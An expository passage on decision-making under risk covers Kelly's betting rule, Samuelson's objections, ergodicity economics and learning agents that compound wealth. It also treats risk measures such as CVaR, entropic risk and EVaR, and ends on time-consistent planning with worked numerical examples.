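Kelly (1956) arrived at this rule in *A New Interpretation of Information Rate* while looking for a practical meaning for Claude Shannon's measure of how much information a noisy line can carry. He imagined a gambler who hears baseball results over a private wire while bets are still open. If the wire is right with probability q and wrong with probability p, the gambler should bet a fraction q − p of his capital at even odds. His capital's growth rate, in doublings per bet, then equals the wire's information rate in bits.

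Kelly showed that in a game that never ends, this gambler will, with probability one, "eventually get ahead and stay ahead" of anyone who stakes a different fixed fraction. Each round multiplies wealth by an independent random factor. This adds an independent random amount to the logarithm of wealth, so the law of large numbers applies. Kelly insisted that his reason for using the logarithm was unrelated to how the gambler values money.

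He acknowledged that his result compares the rule only with other fixed fractions. He wrote that if the game stops after a set number of bets, the best stake depends on how the gambler values being broke and having a fortune. The rule also assumes that the gambler can reinvest his winnings. If his wife let him bet one dollar a week but not reinvest, he should maximise the expected gain on each bet. The delivery robot is in the same position because it cannot stake the points from past trips on the next one.

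The guarantee can also take a long time to show. In the coin game, the quarter stake's advantage over not playing has a spread-to-margin ratio of about 18 in logarithms, so it takes around 320 rounds to show. Against someone who stakes one eighth, it takes around 1,300. In the 51% game, the player needs about 10,000 rounds for a reliable advantage over someone who never bets. *On the Extensive Number of Plays to Achieve Superior Performance* similarly finds that the long run can be quite long for risky business ventures and undiversified speculative investments, but only moderately long when the risk is low.

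In *A response to Professor Paul A. Samuelson's objections*, Ziemba (2016) recommends Kelly's rule but shows how badly a series of bets can turn out. He reports 1,000 simulated runs, each starting with $1,000 and consisting of 700 bets that return an average of $1.14 per dollar staked. He compares the full Kelly stake with *half Kelly*, which bets half as much.

| | Full Kelly | Half Kelly |
|---|---|---|
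| Lowest final wealth | $18 | $145 |
| Median final wealth | $17,269 | $8,043 |
| Runs that ended above $1,000 | 870 | 954 |
| Runs that ended above $100,000 | 166 | 1 |

The worst full-Kelly run lost more than 98% of the fund, even though every bet was favourable and the player never borrowed.

### Samuelson's objection

Samuelson accepted Kelly's mathematics but not the advice people drew from it. In *The “Fallacy” of Maximizing the Geometric Mean in Long Sequences* (1971, reprinted in 2011), he agreed that in a long sequence, the strategy with the fastest typical growth is "virtually certain" to end with more wealth than a different one. He denied that this strategy must therefore have the highest expected utility, or even nearly the highest.

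His counterexample uses utility functions that are powers of wealth. Because the rounds are independent, the expectation of a power of final wealth is the product of the expectations for each round. The best stake is therefore the same whether one round remains or a thousand. In the coin game, the quarter stake is best only for someone with logarithmic utility. Someone whose utility is the square root of wealth should always stake one half, and someone whose utility is −1/w, where w is wealth, should always stake about one eighth.

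Suppose two players bet on the same 1,000 coin tosses, one staking a quarter of their money each time and the other a half. The player who stakes a quarter finishes ahead of the other about 96% of the time. But if both start with a square-root utility of one, their expected utility at the end is about 106 for the quarter stake and about 500 for the half stake. With more tosses, the quarter stake becomes more likely to win, but the half stake's lead in expected utility also grows, because its rare wins become so large.

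This extends Samuelson's earlier objection to always choosing the option more likely to leave the player better off. In *Why We Should Not Make Mean Log of Wealth Big*, he again conceded that someone who maximises the average logarithm of wealth will almost certainly beat him in the end, while he acts to meet his own "tastes for risk".

Ziemba calls Samuelson's points theoretically correct, but replies that defenders of the rule never claimed it was best for every utility function. He quotes Harry Markowitz, who thought it reasonable to say that the faster-growing portfolio "does better in the long run" but added that an investor with a finite life need not hold it. That distinction seems right. Kelly's theorem describes what will happen in the long run, but recommending a bet also requires a premise about how the player values final wealth.

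### Ergodicity economics

The physicist Ole Peters and his colleagues have tried to do without this further premise. Their research programme, *ergodicity economics*, starts from the difference between the time average and the average over runs. In *The Ergodicity Problem in Economics* (2019), Peters objects that expected wealth is an average over imagined copies of a person, who cannot share their winnings with one another, while the actual person lives through only one sequence of gains and losses. He proposes that people should maximise the growth rate of their wealth over time.

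To define that rate, Peters first considers how wealth would grow without randomness, and looks for a function v(x) of wealth x that would then rise at a constant rate. This function is x itself if a person earns a fixed sum each month, and the logarithm of x if wealth grows by a fixed percentage. He then adds random variation to v. Over a long run, the average change in v equals its expected change, so the person can maximise that expectation. For the coin game, this gives Kelly's stake of one quarter.

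The calculation is the same as maximising expected utility with v as the utility function. Peters acknowledges this, and his earlier paper *The time resolution of the St Petersburg paradox* describes its formula as mathematically equivalent to Daniel Bernoulli's logarithmic utility. In *Evaluating gambles using dynamics*, he and the physicist Murray Gell-Mann had worked out which utility function matches additive growth and which matches multiplicative growth. He credits Kelly and others with the mathematics, and describes his own contribution as framing it as a question of ergodicity. (According to a teaching handout, Fight Finance's *coin flip games*, Samuelson's 1971 paper already had a gamble that turned each dollar into $2.70 or $0.30. Its mean gain is 50%, but it typically loses 10% a round.)

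In the usual theory, the curve describes a person's attitude to risk, whereas for Peters it describes how that person's wealth changes. He writes, "Perhaps people aren't so different, but their circumstances are". In his earlier paper, he also complains that people can use the freedom to choose a utility function to justify reckless behaviour. For example, expected utility theory lets the player with square-root utility stake half their money in every round, even though their median wealth never grows.

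Doctor, Wakker and Wang (2020), in *Economists’ views on the ergodicity problem*, correctly reply that expected utility theory does not assume ergodicity or require parallel copies of anyone. The theory uses the expectation to rank uncertain prospects, and nobody has to receive the expected value. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem showed that conditions on preferences can justify this ranking without averages over time or people. Peters has a strong case against maximising expected wealth, but economists had stopped treating that as a general theory of choice long before he made it.

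They also give an example in which maximising growth seems clearly wrong. A person with $10,000 faces three rounds. Under process A, each round divides wealth by 1,000, which leaves about a thousandth of a cent. Under process B, each round multiplies wealth by 10 with probability 0.9999, and otherwise by 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰. B has a more than 99.9% chance of leading to $10 million, so almost everyone would choose it. Yet A has the higher average growth rate, because the expected change per round in the base-10 logarithm of wealth is −3 for A and about −19 for B.

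Defenders of growth rates can answer that three rounds are not a long run, and that over enough rounds B will almost surely leave less than A because of its disasters. But then they need another principle for deciding when a run is long enough. The example also depends on the logarithm being far lower at 10⁻²⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰ dollars than at a thousandth of a cent, though both amounts are worthless. Because the logarithm falls without limit near zero, someone who maximises expected log wealth will refuse any gamble that could lose everything, however unlikely the loss or large the possible gain.

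Doctor and colleagues add that people don't care only about wealth at the end of life. A single growth rate doesn't account for the fact that people spend money along the way, want more of it while raising children, and try to avoid large temporary drops in income.

The argument continued in *Econ Journal Watch*. In *The Limitations of Growth-Optimal Approaches to Decision Making Under Uncertainty*, Ford and Kay (2023) described ergodicity economics as traditional growth optimisation with "a new metaphysical justification" and argued that no general theory of choice under uncertainty can leave out psychology. Hulme, Vanhoyweghen and colleagues (2023), a group that includes Peters, replied that Ford and Kay had wrongly assumed that ergodicity economics applies only when no measurable uncertainty remains. Ford and Kay responded that their criticism still stood.

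The coin game suggests that Hulme and colleagues are right about the uncertainty, but preferences also matter. After 1,000 rounds with a quarter stake, the average growth rate is between about 0.3% and 1% a round in two-thirds of runs. That small difference compounds to final wealth of anywhere between about 15 and 17,000 times the starting amount. Two people can reasonably disagree about how much typical growth to give up for a better result at the bottom of that range, and the growth rate alone cannot resolve that disagreement.

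Ordinary risk aversion is enough to avoid ruin in the 51% game. A commenter on the forum post *exploring ergodicity in the context of longtermism* shows this using square-root utility. A person with one unit of wealth has a utility of 1 if they decline and an expected utility of about 0.72 if they stake everything, so they should decline. The commenter adds that some utilitarians dislike this answer because, when applied to saving lives, it implies that each additional life saved is worth less than the one before. Someone who rejects that implication and whose successes compound still has a reason to stake everything.

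### An experiment with compounding wealth

In expected utility theory, the utility curve describes the person, so it should stay the same when that person switches from additive to multiplicative gambles. Ergodicity economics holds that the curve depends on the circumstances and should change from a straight line to a logarithm. *Ergodicity-breaking reveals time optimal decision making in humans* (Meder et al., 2021) tested these predictions in Copenhagen.

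Each participant started each half of the experiment with about $150 and made 312 choices between gambles. In one half, the gambles were over fixed sums. For example, participants chose between an even chance of winning $40 or losing $30 and an even chance of winning $30 or losing $20. In the other half, the gambles were over fixed percentages of their money. One choice was between an even chance of doubling their money or losing 70% of it and an even chance of gaining 30% or losing 20%. The first gamble has a mean gain of 15%, but repeated play typically shrinks wealth by about 23% a round. The second has a mean gain of 5%, and repeated play typically grows wealth by about 2% a round.

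The analysis covered 11,232 choices by 18 people. The researchers fitted a utility function with a parameter η that is 0 for a straight line and 1 for a logarithm. Everyone became more cautious when the gambles were multiplicative. On the whole, the estimates of η were near 0 for gambles over fixed sums and near 1 for gambles over percentages, as ergodicity economics predicts.

Doctor and colleagues criticised an early version of the study. The experimenters paid out on only 10 randomly chosen rounds from each half, and replaced sequences that would have put the final payment below zero or above about $560. Participants therefore never received most of the amounts they chose between, but the analysis treated each round as a separate decision with its own payoff. Doctor and colleagues argue that the analysis should have applied utility to the final payment. They also suggest that people find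 compounding harder to calculate, and that this uncertainty about the odds made them more cautious in the multiplicative half.

This alternative explanation predicts the direction of the change but not its size, while ergodicity economics predicts that η will rise by about 1. That counts in favour of Peters's account. But the two halves of the experiment differed in difficulty as well as in how wealth changed, so it can't show how much each difference contributed. Hulme and colleagues say that recent laboratory experiments have also supported predictions that differ from those of expected utility theory. Even if they are right, a theory that predicts how people gamble may be a poor guide to how they should gamble.

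### Teaching a learning agent to compound

Changing only the reward can make a planner that maximises expected return bet more cautiously, following Kelly's rule. The reward in round t becomes ln(Wₜ/Wₜ₋₁), where Wₜ is wealth after that round. The rewards over a run then add up to the logarithm of the ratio of final to starting wealth, and in the coin game the usual backward calculation gives a stake of a quarter of current wealth in every round.

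This is easy when the programmer knows how wealth compounds. A learning agent usually has to find out by trial and error, and standard methods do badly even in the coin game. Baumann and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained an agent to choose its own stake using proximal policy optimisation, a widely used learning algorithm. The agent did better than one that stakes everything, but it still lost money over time. Maximising the average reward per step favours staking everything, because that objective also takes the expectation before compounding losses can show.

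A method published in 2025 by a team including Baumann and Peters learns from data how to transform returns. The algorithm first records how the size of the rewards changes with the return collected so far. It then constructs a function h that evens out this variation, and trains the agent on changes in h instead of the original rewards. In the coin game, a player with twice as much money gains and loses twice as much. Taking logarithms makes the gains and losses the same size at every level of wealth, so h should be close to a logarithm. An agent trained with this method learned a stake that made money. The method needs a record of returns before it can learn h, which restricts it to simple settings or to algorithms that update the policy only after collecting a whole series of returns.

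Sheng and Baumann (2025), in *Beyond expected value*, instead add a growth term to the objective. Their agent maximises

(1 − λ) × expected discounted return + λ × estimated growth rate,

where λ is a weight between 0 and 1. For returns that compound, they show that the *geometric mean* gives the growth rate. This is the steady factor per round that would produce the same final result, such as 0.949 in the coin game. For other tasks, they use a substitute. The algorithm adds up the last N rewards, takes the Nth root of the total's size, and keeps its sign. With N = 2, this is the square root of the sum of two rewards, which has only a loose connection to long-run growth.

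Sheng and Baumann tested the method in two standard simulations. In Lunar Lander, where an agent steers a spacecraft down to a landing pad, every positive λ they tried beat the ordinary method. In Cart-Pole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, most values did. Both the median and the mean return improved. But Cart-Pole gives a fixed reward for each step the pole stays up, so nothing compounds, and they call its rewards relatively ergodic. The improvement there must come from something other than better handling of compounding.

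A third approach, by Verbruggen, Vanhoyweghen and Ginis, keeps the rewards unchanged and makes the agent face the same choice many times within one training episode. Baumann and colleagues illustrate it with an agent that chooses between a safe multiplier and a risky one. With the coin game's multipliers and a safe option that leaves wealth unchanged, an agent that maximises expected wealth abandons the risky option when the chance of a loss exceeds about 56%. An agent that maximises growth abandons it at about 44%. Training over repeated rounds moved the agents' switching point from the kind of threshold that maximises expected wealth towards the kind that maximises growth.

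This method's success is surprising, because staking everything still has the highest expected final wealth however many rounds an episode contains. Baumann and colleagues explain that in long episodes, very large gains become so rare that the average the agent sees is close to a typical result. If so, the method depends on the agent seeing too few episodes to estimate the expectation properly. With 100 rounds of the coin game, the agent would need tens of thousands of episodes to be likely to see even one of the runs that account for most of the mean. An agent with far more training data might go back to larger stakes, so putting the preference for growth into the reward would be safer.

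Researchers have tried these methods only on relatively simple tasks, such as the coin game, Cart-Pole, Lunar Lander and a simulated arm reaching for a target. Baumann and colleagues say that harder environments will need significant further work, partly because the right transformation may depend on the agent's state and actions. They add that nobody has a good measure of how non-ergodic the standard test tasks are. Sheng and Baumann's theory assumes that the process can reach any state from any other, so it does not cover a robot that can be destroyed.

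## Ways to measure the risk of a plan

Logarithmic utility makes a planner cautious by changing the value of each result. A planner can also leave the results as they are and change how it summarises them. A *risk measure* is a rule that turns the whole distribution of a cost or reward into one number, which the planner uses to compare plans. The mean and the worst case are the simplest examples. Majumdar and Pavone (2017), in *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?*, say that robotics relies mostly on these two and that neither suits a self-driving car. Passengers want more assurance than that the car does not crash on average, and a car that planned for the worst case would never drive.

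We can compare the main alternatives using a planner that must choose between a certain loss of 10 and a gamble that loses 5 with probability 98% and 100 with probability 2%. Every measure below gives the certain loss a value of 10, so the planner takes the gamble if the measure gives it a value below 10. The gamble's mean loss is 6.9, and its worst case is 100.

### Variance and good surprises

Investors have long weighed expected gain against variance, the square of the standard deviation. A planner dealing with costs can do the same by minimising the mean plus β times the variance. The gamble has a standard deviation of 13.3 and a variance of about 177, so the planner refuses it if β is above about 0.0175. Because variance is in squared units, β has to change if the costs are in cents instead of dollars. Moldovan and Abbeel point out that the standard deviation avoids this problem. If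 the planner minimises the mean plus k standard deviations, it refuses the gamble when k is above 0.23.

Both rules penalise unexpectedly low costs as well as high ones. Suppose the seller of the sure option adds a 10% chance of a full refund. The buyer cannot lose, and the mean cost falls from 10 to 9. But the variance rises from 0 to 9, so the mean plus the variance is 18, and a planner with β = 1 would rather pay 10 with no chance of a refund. Using the mean plus one standard deviation leads to the same mistake, because it gives 12.

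In an example from Majumdar and Pavone, a robot chooses between two controllers. In four equally likely situations, the first has losses of 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the second has losses of 2, 2, 3 and 4. The mean plus the variance is 3.75 for the first and about 3.44 for the second. A robot that minimizes this sum would pick the second controller, even though its loss is higher in one of the four situations and the same in the rest.

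The *upper semideviation* avoids this by counting only costs above the mean. It is the square root of the average squared excess over the mean. Adding it to the mean gives 9.9 for the refund offer, which is better than 10, and about 20 for the gamble.

### Percentiles and limits on failure

The *95th percentile* of a cost, also called the 95% *value at risk*, is the smallest amount that the cost has at most a 5% chance of exceeding. For the gamble it is 5, because its cost has only a 2% chance of exceeding 5. The 99th percentile is 100.

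A planner that uses the 95th percentile takes the gamble, and would still take it if the bad result cost a million instead of 100. In another of Majumdar and Pavone's examples, one plan costs 1, 2 or 3 with probabilities 40%, 40% and 20%. A second plan has the same probabilities but costs 1, 1.99 or ten billion. The 70th-percentile cost is 2 for the first plan and 1.99 for the second, so a planner that minimises it chooses the second.

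Capping a percentile of the cost is equivalent to capping the probability of failure. If any cost above 50 counts as failure, keeping the 95th percentile at or below 50 is the same as keeping the chance of failure at or below 5%. Engineers call such a limit a *chance constraint*. Majumdar and Pavone consider it suitable for failures that either happen or don't, such as hitting an obstacle, but not for failures that vary in size.

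A planner can instead add a penalty K to the cost for each failure. The gamble's mean cost then becomes 6.9 + 0.02K, and the planner rejects it when K is above 155. With a 5% limit on the chance of failure, the planner treats a 2% chance as no worse than none, so it would take the gamble to avoid a sure cost of 6.91. But it would reject a 5.1% chance, however large the saving. With a penalty, each extra percentage point of failure probability adds the same amount to the mean cost, and a large enough saving can offset it.

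A limit on how often a plan may fail is easier to set than a penalty when a regulator or customer has specified the limit but nobody can say how much a failure costs. If the cost of failure is known, the penalty may just correct the expected cost, as with the missed meeting in the flight example. If the bad result costs more than 255, the expected cost alone rules out the gamble.

### The mean of the worst results

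*Conditional value at risk*, or CVaR, is the mean of the worst results, up to a chosen share of the probability. The gamble's worst 5% consists of the 2% chance of paying 100 and a further 3% chance of paying 5, so its CVaR is

(0.02 × 100 + 0.03 × 5) / 0.05 = 43.

This differs from the average of all costs above the 95th percentile, which is 100, and from the average of all costs at or above it, which is 6.9. Ahmadi-Javid and Pichler (2017), in *An Analytical Study of Norms and Banach Spaces*, give a general formula that also works when a possible result straddles the cut-off. For a cost J and a share δ, it is

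CVaR_δ(J) = the minimum over t of t + E[max(J − t, 0)] / δ.

For the gamble, the best t is 5, which gives 5 + 0.02 × 95 / 0.05 = 43. (Ahmadi-Javid and Pichler call this the 95% level, because they state the share of results left out.)

CVaR depends on the size of a disaster as well as its probability. If the bad result cost 1,000, CVaR would rise from 43 to 403, while the 95th percentile would stay at 5. According to Majumdar and Pavone, in 2014 the Basel Committee, which sets international standards for banks, replaced value at risk with CVaR in its market risk guidelines.

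### Exponential utility and the entropic risk measure

Exponential utility gives a measure that depends on every possible result. The utility of a cost J is −e^(J/θ), where the *scale* θ has the same units as J. A smaller scale means more caution. The person with a risk aversion of 0.005 per dollar in the discussion of Samuelson's bet has a scale of $200.

The *entropic risk measure* is the sure cost that this person finds exactly as bad as the gamble. Setting e^(c/θ) equal to E[e^(J/θ)] and solving for c gives

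ERM_θ(J) = θ ln E[e^(J/θ)].

At a scale of 100, the expectation is 0.98 × e^0.05 + 0.02 × e¹, or about 1.085. The gamble therefore counts as 100 × ln 1.085, or about 8.1, and the planner takes it. At a scale of 50, the gamble counts as 10.4 and the planner refuses it. The decision changes at a scale of about 54. The measure approaches the mean as θ grows and the worst case as θ shrinks towards zero.

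When θ is large compared with the costs, the measure is close to the mean plus the variance divided by 2θ. At θ = 50, this approximation gives 8.7, which is low enough to reverse the decision. The approximation leaves out how lopsided the distribution is, which matters a lot when most of the risk comes from one rare disaster.

*Risk-Aware General-Utility Markov Decision Processes* (Santos, Vital et al., 2026) illustrates the measure with a robot that should divide its time as evenly as possible among three rooms. Entering the third room may damage the robot beyond repair. One policy tries to enter it, and the other alternates between the two safe rooms and always gets the same middling score. Trying the third room is better when the measure is nearly risk-neutral, but staying out is better when the measure is sufficiently risk-averse.

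### Entropic value at risk

Few people know their scale θ, but many can say how small they want the chance of a bad result to be. *Entropic value at risk*, or EVaR, takes that probability as its setting. Amir Ahmadi-Javid introduced it in *Entropic Value-at-Risk* (2012). Moldovan and Abbeel reached the same formula by way of probability bounds and called it the "Chernoff functional". For a probability δ, it is

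EVaR_δ(J) = the infimum over θ > 0 of θ ln E[e^(J/θ)] + θ ln(1/δ).

The first term is the entropic risk measure, and the second is a charge that grows with θ and with the required safety. The formula comes from Markov's inequality, which says that a non-negative quantity reaches a given level with a probability of at most its mean divided by that level. Applied to e^(J/θ), it gives

P(J ≥ c) ≤ E[e^(J/θ)] / e^(c/θ).

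The right-hand side equals δ when c = θ ln E[e^(J/θ)] + θ ln(1/δ). For each θ, the probability that the cost reaches this c is therefore at most δ. EVaR is the lowest value of c that any θ gives.

At δ = 1, the charge disappears, a very large θ is best, and EVaR equals the mean. As δ approaches zero, it approaches the worst case. Ahmadi-Javid and Pichler show that it already equals the worst case once δ is no larger than the probability of the worst result. For the gamble, this happens at 2%. (Moldovan and Abbeel state that the cost has at most a probability δ of reaching EVaR, but at 1% the gamble's EVaR is 100 and the chance of paying 100 is 2%. The guarantee holds for exceeding EVaR.)

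At 5%, the best θ is about 16.5 and the gamble's EVaR is about 87, twice its CVaR of 43. EVaR is never below CVaR at the same setting, so a plan that keeps EVaR within a limit also keeps CVaR within it. *EVaR-Optimal Arm Identification in Bandits* (2025) therefore describes EVaR as a conservative certificate.

The gap is much smaller when costs follow a normal distribution. At the 5% level, the percentile is 1.64 standard deviations above the mean, CVaR is 2.06 above it and EVaR is 2.45 above it. A normally distributed cost with the gamble's mean and standard deviation would have an EVaR of only about 39. So the choice of measure matters most for lopsided distributions, where a plan usually goes well but occasionally ends in disaster.

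EVaR also reflects improvements that leave CVaR unchanged. Suppose that half of the time when the gamble would have lost 5, it now loses nothing. The worst 5% of results are the same, so CVaR stays at 43, while EVaR falls from about 87.3 to 86.9. Ahmadi-Javid and Fallah-Tafti (2019), in *Portfolio optimization with entropic value-at-risk*, consider this sensitivity an important advantage over both CVaR and percentiles. But the fall is small for such a large improvement, so it may still be worth including the mean in the objective if ordinary results matter as well as disasters.

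### Coherent measures

*Coherent Measures of Risk* (Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues, 1999) proposed four properties for a measure of financial risk and called a measure *coherent* if it has all four. Majumdar and Pavone explain the properties by imagining an agency that requires a robot's owner to deposit enough money to cover the robot's possible costs.

*Monotonicity* means that if one plan costs no more than another in every outcome, its deposit is no larger. *Translation invariance* means that adding a sure cost raises the deposit by the same amount. *Positive homogeneity* means that multiplying every possible cost by a positive number multiplies the deposit by that number. *Subadditivity* means that the deposit for two plans together is no larger than the sum of their separate deposits.

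| Measure | Monotone | Translation-invariant | Positively homogeneous | Subadditive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Worst case | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Mean plus a multiple of the variance | No | Yes | No | No |
| Mean plus a multiple of the standard deviation | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Percentile | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| CVaR | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Entropic risk measure | Yes | Yes | No | No |
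| EVaR | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

In *Dynamic Programming for Epistemic Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes*, Benyamine, Grand-Clément and colleagues (2026) also classify the mean, CVaR and EVaR as coherent, but not percentiles or the entropic risk measure. Majumdar and Pavone's table marks the mean plus a multiple of the variance as not translation-invariant. This is a mistake, because adding a fixed cost to every outcome raises the mean by that amount and leaves the variance unchanged.

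Three independent copies of the gamble show why percentiles are not subadditive. Each has a 95th percentile of 5, so the separate deposits come to 15. But the chance that at least one goes wrong is 5.9%, just over 5%, so the 95th percentile of the total is 110. An owner could get around the agency's rule by registering each robot separately.

Positive homogeneity is harder to defend. Föllmer and Weber (2015), in *The Axiomatic Approach to Risk Measures for Capital Determination*, object that it makes any multiple of an acceptable position acceptable, however large. A planner that uses the entropic risk measure with a scale of 100 takes the original gamble but refuses it if all the amounts double, because the gamble then counts as a cost of 20.8 against a sure cost of 20. That is reasonable for someone who can survive a loss of 100 more easily than one of 200. Föllmer and Weber prefer the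 broader class of *convex* measures, which includes the entropic risk measure. Convex measures still reward diversification but do not have to be positively homogeneous.

The measures also respond differently to repetition. A planner that uses the entropic risk measure has exponential utility, so it makes the same choice for one gamble as for any number of independent copies. A planner that uses CVaR at 5% refuses one gamble but accepts two hundred, much like Samuelson's colleague. It treats one gamble as equivalent to a cost of 43, compared with a sure cost of 10. For a hundred gambles, the figures are about 1,014 and 1,000, and for two hundred, they are about 1,818 and 2,000.

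Every coherent measure is also the highest mean cost over some set of probability distributions. For CVaR at 5%, the set contains every distribution that makes no result more than 20 times as likely as in the original. The chance of paying 100 can then rise from 2% to 40%, which gives a mean of 43. For EVaR, the set contains every distribution whose *relative entropy* from the original, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ, is within a certain limit. At 5%, this lets the chance of paying 100 rise to 87%. A risk-averse planner that trusts its model can therefore make exactly the same choices as a risk-neutral planner that is unsure of its model and plans for the worst case. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) covers this link between risk aversion and *robust* planning, which allows for errors in the transition probabilities.

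### Is the choice arbitrary?

A critic can object that a planner can use these measures to justify whichever option it already prefers, because each family of measures can support either answer about the gamble.

| Measure | Value of the gamble | When the planner takes the gamble |
|---|---|---|
| Mean plus k standard deviations | 20.2 at k = 1 | k below 0.23 |
| Percentile | 5 at the 95th, 100 at the 99th | 98th percentile or lower |
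| CVaR | 43 for the worst 5% | Share above 38% |
| Entropic risk measure | 8.1 at scale 100, 10.4 at scale 50 | Scale above 54 |
| EVaR | 87 at 5% | Setting above 98% |

Coherence does not settle the matter, since the mean and the worst case are both coherent and give opposite answers.

Utility theory narrows the choice of measure. Föllmer and Weber cite a result dating back to the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti in 1931. If a measure is monotone and translation-invariant, and its value is always the sure amount that someone maximising expected utility would find exactly as good as the gamble, then it must be the entropic risk measure, with the mean as a limiting case. Only the scale is left to choose, and it can be found by asking a person about another bet. Someone who is just willing to accept Samuelson's bet has a scale of about $208. If the costs in the gamble are in dollars,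 this person should take it, because it is as bad as a sure cost of about $7.40. If they are in thousands of dollars, the person should refuse it, because it is as bad as a sure cost of about $99,200 and the alternative is a sure cost of $10,000.

A drawback of this answer is that translation invariance makes caution independent of wealth, so no single scale can describe people whose absolute risk aversion falls as they get richer. CVaR, by contrast, violates the independence axiom. It is a case of Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility, with utility proportional to money and a risk function that is zero up to a probability of 1 − δ and then rises linearly to 1. Its defenders therefore need to answer the objections to her theory, including Wakker's point that someone who violates independence may avoid free information.

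Another reply is that organisations often state how much failure they will tolerate. Moldovan and Abbeel mention that Amazon judges its internal services at the 99.9th percentile, so that almost every customer has a good experience. Their traveller to Puerto Rico might similarly ask for a 99% chance of arriving in time. These tolerances are choices too, but customers, regulators and travellers can discuss them more easily than a value of θ. However, Amazon's target limits the share of requests that go badly out of a huge number, so it does not show how much risk to take in a single irreversible decision.

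A tolerance for failure also justifies limiting the probability of failure more directly than it justifies limiting EVaR. Suppose the planner has a budget of 10 and accepts a 5% chance of exceeding it. The gamble meets this requirement, since it goes over budget only 2% of the time. But its EVaR at 5% is 87, so a planner that requires an EVaR of 10 or less will reject it. An EVaR of 10 or less guarantees that a plan meets the 5% requirement, but a plan with a higher EVaR may meet it too.

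*Quantifying Risk Under Evolving Uncertainty* (2026) proposes choosing the EVaR setting according to how far the true probabilities may lie from the model. This lets evidence inform the setting, but it can lead to a very different number. If the planner thinks the chance of paying 100 could be as high as 4% instead of 2%, the matching setting is about 99%. The gamble then counts as 8.8, and the planner takes it. Under this approach, a setting of 5% would make sense only if the planner thought the chance of paying 100 could be as high as 87%.

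Majumdar and Pavone suggest inferring a risk measure from how people judge risks in the same kind of task. This would make the choice of measure less arbitrary if people's judgments were consistent, but in the experiments on repeated gambles, people sometimes changed their answers when they saw the same risk in a different form.

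## Planning over time with a risk-aware objective

A risk measure can rank finished plans, but a planner first has to find a good plan among a vast number. A problem with ten states, two actions and ten steps already has 2¹⁰⁰ policies. A planner that minimises expected cost can avoid searching through them by working backwards from the last decision, as in the icy ramp example. Researchers call this *backward induction*:

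V_t(s) = the minimum over a of E[c(s, a) + V_{t+1}(s′)].

In this problem, the calculation takes about 2,000 multiplications.

A planner that minimizes expected cost can choose an action in each state without considering the cost so far or how likely it is to reach that state, because expectations add and nest. Because they add, the cost so far raises the expected total by the same amount whatever the planner does next. Because they nest, today's expected cost is the probability-weighted average of the expected costs the planner may face tomorrow, so lowering the expected cost from one of tomorrow's states can never raise today's.

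### A plan abandoned halfway

Conditional value at risk (CVaR), the mean of the worst results, does not nest in this way. Take the earlier choice between a certain cost of 10 and a gamble that costs 5 with probability 98% and 100 with probability 2%. Suppose a planner minimizing CVaR at 5% faces this choice only if a machine breaks down, which has a 5% chance, and otherwise pays nothing.

| Plan for a breakdown | CVaR before the machine starts | CVaR after a breakdown |
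|---|---|---|
| Pay 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Take the gamble | 6.9 | 43 |

Before the machine starts, the worst 5% of results are exactly the breakdowns, so CVaR is the mean cost of a breakdown and the planner chooses to gamble if one occurs. After a breakdown, CVaR is the mean cost of the worst 5% of the gamble's results, so the planner chooses to pay 10 instead. It reverses its choice even though its estimate of the gamble's odds is unchanged.

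A measure is *time-consistent* if a plan that will look no riskier than another tomorrow, whatever happens in between, also looks no riskier today. Expected cost is time-consistent, but CVaR is not. Under CVaR, paying 10 will look at least as good tomorrow as gambling, whether or not there is a breakdown, yet gambling looks better today.

### Commit, recalculate or keep a running total

The planner can commit to its original plan, like Thoma's resolute chooser. This keeps the initial CVaR at 6.9, but after a breakdown the planner must take a gamble that is, by its own measure, more than four times as bad as the alternative. Defourny, Ernst and Wehenkel, in *Risk-Aware Decision Making and Dynamic Programming*, object that such a plan makes decisions depend on events that the planner knows have not happened. Here the gamble is acceptable only because the machine might have kept running.

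Alternatively, the planner can use a *nested* risk measure, applying the original measure again at each step with the next step's value as the future cost. This is time-consistent and allows backward induction, but the planner incurs a cost of 10 after a breakdown, so its CVaR at the start is 10 instead of 6.9.

Nested values are also hard to interpret. The nested CVaR of the gambling plan is 43, although the average cost of its worst 5% of runs is 6.9. The calculation takes the worst 5% of the worst 5%, which is one run in 400. Over ten steps, it could be one run in ten trillion. If the planner learned about the breakdown and the result of the gamble at the same moment, there would be only one step and the value would be 6.9, even though the distribution of costs would be the same.

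Defourny and colleagues give an example in which planning step by step lowers the expected return. A planner wants the highest expected return, but the chance of a positive return must be at least 50%. After one step it is in one of two states, and after another it receives −1, 1 or 10. The best overall plan earns 1.32 on average. It accepts a 47.5% chance of a positive return in one state because the chance in the other is 60%. Planning step by step requires at least 50% in both states, which lowers the average to 1.29. These plans choose some actions at random; without randomising, the best overall plan earns 1.12 and the best step-by-step plan earns 0.92. Defourny and colleagues still favour planning step by step as a rule of thumb, because the resulting behaviour is more consistent.

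The planner can also include the cost so far in the state. Suppose the objective is to maximize the chance of keeping the total cost at or below 20. If the cost so far is 5, the planner should choose the certain cost of 10. If it is 15, a further 10 would exceed the limit, while the gamble has a 98% chance of adding only 5. The best action therefore depends on the running total as well as on where the planner is.

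For CVaR, the planner can use the formula given earlier, the minimum over t of t + E[max(J − t, 0)]/δ. With t fixed, the expression being minimized is an expectation, so backward induction works as long as the states record the running total. The planner repeats the calculation for different values of t and keeps the best result. In the breakdown example, t = 0 is one of the best values, and at t = 0 the gamble is better both before and after a breakdown.

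This method finds the plan that a committed planner would follow. It does not remove the conflict, because a planner that chose t again after a breakdown would still change its plan. The method also needs many more states. If each of 100 steps adds a whole number from 0 to 10 to the running total, the total can take 1,001 values, and the planner may need a separate state for each value at every location.

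### Why exponential utility is easier

A planner with exponential utility does not need the running total. It minimises E[e^(J/θ)], where J is the total cost and θ is the scale introduced earlier. Since e^((x + y)/θ) equals e^(x/θ) × e^(y/θ), a cost already paid multiplies the value of every option by the same factor and leaves their order unchanged. Backward induction then uses products instead of sums:

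W_t(s) = the minimum over a of E[e^(c(s, a)/θ) × W_{t+1}(s′)].

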